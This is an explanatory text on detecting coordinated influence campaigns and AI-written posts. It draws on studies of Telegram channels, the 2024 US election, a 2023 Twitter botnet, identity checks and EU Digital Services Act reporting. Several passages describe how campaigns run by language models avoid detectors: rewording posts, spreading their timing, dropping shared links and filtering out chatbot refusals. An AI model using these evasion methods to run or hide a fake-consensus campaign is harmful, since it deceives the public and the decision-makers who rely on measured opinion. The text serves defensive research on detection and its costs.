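Someone who plants a post in favour of a proposal wants the classifier to label it correctly, so a more accurate classifier does not prevent this. An analyst has to look beyond the text, either for accounts that act together more often than chance would explain or for evidence that the named author really sent the post. The first method wrongly flags some genuine users as part of a campaign, and the second can take away their anonymity.

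### Linking accounts and allowing for chance

The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The analyst picks an action that accounts can share, such as posting the same URL or writing similar text. Software scores each pair of accounts by how often they do this and connects the pairs that score above zero. Many of these connections don't indicate coordination, because people who follow the same news share the same articles. The analyst therefore removes connections that chance could explain and examines the groups that remain.

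The simplest way to remove weak links is to set a fixed cutoff, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) tried a similarity cutoff of 0.9, which left only six links in the whole network. Cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.5 produced larger "coordinated" groups from the same data.

An analyst can better justify the cutoff by comparing it with chance. Suppose 1,000 accounts each post in 20 of the 720 two-minute slots in a day, and the analyst links any two accounts that share at least five slots. The table shows how many of the 499,500 pairs would share that many slots by chance.

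| When people post | Average shared slots per pair | Pairs linked by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At any time of day | 0.56 | About 58 |
| All in the same six hours | 2.2 | About 26,000 |

Most people post in the evening, so an analyst who ignored this would find thousands of suspicious pairs of accounts in a network with no campaign. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) suggested shuffling the real data many times to randomly reassign who shared what, and keeping only the connections between accounts that rarely appear in the shuffled versions. For timing, the shuffle also has to preserve the hours when people are normally active. Combining actions helps too, since two accounts are less likely to share both a link and a sentence by accident.

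In the last step, the analyst looks for tight clusters and unusually strong links, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes, and then reads what the accounts have posted. The software can show that accounts behave alike, but the analyst needs other evidence to show why.

### Reworded campaigns on Telegram

Language models make shared wording easy to avoid. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how much this matters on Telegram, where "channels" broadcast messages to subscribers. They collected posts about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran from 195 real channels, then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data. They posted nothing on Telegram. For each invented channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed the campaign's message.

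They then ran five detectors. The table gives the AUROC for four of them, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one.

| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | AUROC | Harder campaign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
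| Similar words | Reworded, with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded, without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The fifth detector looked for shared links. It found every campaign that used one and was useless against the rest.

Comparing channels by meaning worked even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. It worked poorly only on quiet campaigns, where the AUROC overstates its performance. On average, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, because some genuine channels resembled each other more than the campaign's channels did.

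However, a campaign that posts less often to avoid detection needs more channels. To plant 20,000 posts in a week, it needs about 700 channels if each posts four times a day, and about 2,900 if each posts once. Detection can therefore make a campaign more expensive even if it doesn't find the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which language models ran 100 channels, and every detector failed on it. Posts from the simulated genuine channels were so alike that their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. Schroeder and colleagues, whose *Science* article warned of fabricated consensus, recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms of AI agents. Such tests could badly mislead a platform unless the simulated public is as varied as the real one. Detectors may also come to fail this way on real data, since people's posts could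 become more alike as more people write with AI.

### AI-written posts in the 2024 US election

Another approach is to look for AI-written text across a whole stream of posts instead of in one post at a time. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, November 2026), Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, the relative of BERT described earlier, performed best. Combining its results by user, time and topic revealed clear patterns in the artificial campaigns.

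Combining results helps because a detector makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate over many posts. Suppose it recognises 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. A topic with 1,000 human-written posts an hour will usually produce between 81 and 119 flags. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written posts, the expected number rises to 170, well above that range, but if it adds only ten, the expected number is 107, which is within it. An earlier study, *Lost in Transformation*, likewise found that unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

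In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test because nobody knows which election posts AI wrote. Ordinary supporters who polished their posts with a chatbot could have caused part of the rise, and their opinions should still be counted. A campaign can also switch to a model whose text the detector was not trained on. *When Detection Fails* (2025) criticises much of the research for assuming that the defender knows which model wrote the text.

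Human readers are also poor at recognizing AI-written posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) reports a study in which 1,122 people compared real and AI-written posts about a 2024 presidential debate. They identified the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons, slightly better than chance. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, objected that AI may also have written some of the supposedly human posts, which would make the participants seem less accurate than they were.

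### What gave away a botnet in 2023

Early AI-run accounts were sometimes easy to find because they accidentally posted a chatbot's refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for a stock phrase in which a chatbot describes itself as a language model, and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. A match didn't prove that an AI ran the account, since people also quote chatbots. But some of the accounts repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, and a search for those links led to a network of 1,140 accounts.

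Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media reported that the accounts' coordination exposed them, but that the best AI-text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts.

Both clues depend on careless operators. A simple filter can delete refusals before an account posts them, and an operator can leave out the links, which was enough to defeat the link detector on Telegram. But some operators are still careless. In 2024, the researcher Elise Thomas used "refusals and confessions" to confirm a network of pro-Trump accounts, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that had posted identical or nearly identical text between May 2024 and March 2026, a total of 495 million posts. Old methods still find a great deal, but these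 finds are little help in estimating how many careful campaigns they miss.

### Genuine people who look coordinated

On Telegram, when the detector that compared meaning was set to catch 80% of the channels in a campaign, its false positive rate was at most 0.3% for a loud campaign and 16.6% for the hardest quiet one. Suppose the same rates held on a platform with a million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to a campaign. The detector would catch 1,600 of those accounts. It would also wrongly flag up to about 3,000 other accounts if the campaign was loud, or about 166,000 if it was as hard to detect as that quiet one.

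| Campaign | Planted accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 1,600 | About 3,000 | 65% |
| Quiet | 1,600 | About 166,000 | 99% |

Even at the lower rate, almost two genuine users are flagged for each planted account. Automatically suspending every flagged account would be indefensible, and reviewers could not check 166,000 accounts quickly.

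The mistakes also affected some groups of channels more than others. In the quiet campaign, the detector flagged 30% of genuine channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compared words had an even wider gap, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their exact rates are unreliable. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think channels are at risk if they relay the same agencies or echo each other.

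Such a filter could distort opinion monitoring about as much as the campaign it was meant to remove. In the earlier example, 40,000 genuine posts support a proposal and 60,000 oppose it. Even with no planted posts, if a filter wrongly discards 30% of the opposing posts and 2% of the supportive ones, measured support rises from 40% to 48%.

Sincere campaigns are especially likely to cause false alarms. A trade union might ask its members to post a suggested message on the morning of a vote, and their posts would then have similar wording, shared links and close timing. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people can also act alike without an organiser. They might, for example, all be reacting to the same speech.

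Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) argued in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* that paid campaigns leave detectable patterns, partly because the organisers' interests differ from those of the people they pay. Someone paid to post may copy a message to save effort. A language model can write a new version every time at almost no cost, so copied messages have probably become a less useful clue.

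Hiding who organised a set of posts is a better reason for suspicion than the posts being similar. A union can say openly that it asked its members to post, while a firm that invents residents has to hide its role. Miriam Milzner, a co-author of research at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, argues that the effort a campaign puts into disguising itself reveals what its organisers would lose if exposed. An analyst who can't establish who organised a cluster should report the totals with and without it, so that decision-makers can see how much it changes them.

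### Asking people whether they sent a comment

An agency can contact a random sample of the people named on the comments it receives. The Los Angeles air-quality agency tried this and got five replies, a response rate of about 3%. At that rate, an agency would have to contact about 3,300 people to get 96 replies, enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points. Even then, the people who reply might differ from those who don't, so calling 200 people persistently would probably tell the agency more than emailing 3,300 people once.

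The check requires every commenter to give a real name and contact details. That can silence a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord, or an employee who knows a company is breaking the rules.

Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency is considering human verification for every comment. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests asking for a ZIP code or a question about the person's stake in the matter. He also suggests letting people comment anonymously once the agency has validated them. A ZIP code reveals little about a person, but it is weak evidence of who is commenting, because a campaign that has a list of residents' names probably has their addresses too.

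A bill introduced in California in February 2026 would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. An agency would first have to recognise such feedback, and it might throw out letters that residents had drafted with a chatbot but sincerely meant.

### Verified accounts and proofs of personhood

A platform can check people's identity when they open an account, for example by asking for a passport. This makes it harder to create thousands of fake accounts, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules may endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. Even if the platform never displays the names, a government could demand them or a hacker could steal them. Also, millions of people online have no identity document.

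Attackers can still gain control of verified accounts. Many accounts in Turkey's fake-trend attacks belonged to real people who had given away their passwords, and a badge would have made those accounts more convincing. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check periodically. They also worry that if people and ranking software rely too much on badges, celebrities and politicians will crowd out ordinary users.

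A proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. In one common design, an issuer such as a government office checks a person once and puts a cryptographic credential on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that the credential is valid and sends a code unique to that person on that site. A second account would produce the same code, so the website can refuse it. Each website receives a different code, so websites can't use the codes to match a person's accounts.

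If an analyst counted each person once, a campaign would need 20,000 people's credentials to match the effect of the 20,000 planted posts in the earlier example. It could still rent them, which at £5 each would cost £100,000. That is a serious obstacle for campaigners in a local planning dispute, but perhaps not for a government or a large industry.

Speakers still lose some anonymity. The issuer knows who has enrolled, and a system that scans faces or eyes creates sensitive records. The single code also links everything a person does on one website, so someone who reveals their name once may expose years of posts. People who now keep a separate account for a sensitive subject would lose that protection.

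Schroeder and colleagues favour letting verified people post anonymously, with cryptography to protect their privacy. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee to deter botnets. A £1 fee would cost someone running 20,000 accounts £20,000, but card payments usually reveal the payer's name. None of these checks shows that people believe what they post, since a verified person can still be paid to post.

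### Raising the cost of a campaign

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop every campaign. They want to make campaigns harder and more expensive to run, and to make discovery both more likely and more costly for the people behind them. They propose several measures beyond identity checks:

- **Constant monitoring.** Platforms would scan live traffic for unusual coordination, under public audit, and judge how accounts behave instead of whether their posts are true.
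- **"AI shields".** Users could choose to label, hide or rank down posts that probably come from a swarm.
- **An independent observatory.** Researchers, charities and international institutions would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.
- **Less profit.** Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement in rankings and publish audited figures for bot traffic.
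- **Notice of flags.** Companies would promptly disclose when they had flagged an account for coordination and let people challenge mistakes.

Detectors often flag genuine users, so it is essential to notify those users and give them a way to challenge mistakes. The shields have a similar weakness because the planned warning system would use feedback from users. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could submit false reports about its opponents and approve its own posts.

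Their most controversial proposal is to let defensive AI agents answer a detected campaign with clearly labelled messages. They call this perhaps the most perilous option because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under independent oversight.

Platforms may also have little reason to act, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They also warn that badly written rules could let governments punish platforms selectively.

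### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act already imposes some duties of this kind on the largest platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including "inauthentic use" and automated exploitation. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, with particular attention to fundamental rights.

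Neither article caps the number of fake accounts or requires users to prove their identity. A platform could respond by improving how it detects coordination, but it should also consider the genuine users the detector would flag.

Article 15 requires reports on automated moderation that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that accuracy can be high even when a filter works poorly. They built a filter that looked for ten keywords in 1.7 million comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter found only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless. Yet its accuracy, the share of all comments it handled correctly, was nearly 95%, compared with 94% for a filter that removed nothing.

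They recommend that platforms instead report recall and precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules). Low precision means a platform removes too much legitimate speech, and low recall means it leaves too much abuse online.

The Act also does not define what counts as a correct decision. A platform could judge its filter against the law or its own rules, and could choose which posts to test. Wei and colleagues warn that companies may pick whatever makes them look best.

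Measuring recall takes a lot of work because people have to look for violations among the posts that the filter left up. In the keyword test, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes a random sample of about 2,200 comments, but if the share were 0.1%, it would take about 96,000. Wei and colleagues cut the work by up to half by sorting comments with a classifier, then sampling more heavily from the groups where people's labels were hardest to predict.

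This method can't provide a reliable recall figure for planted posts, since people can't dependably recognise them from the text alone.
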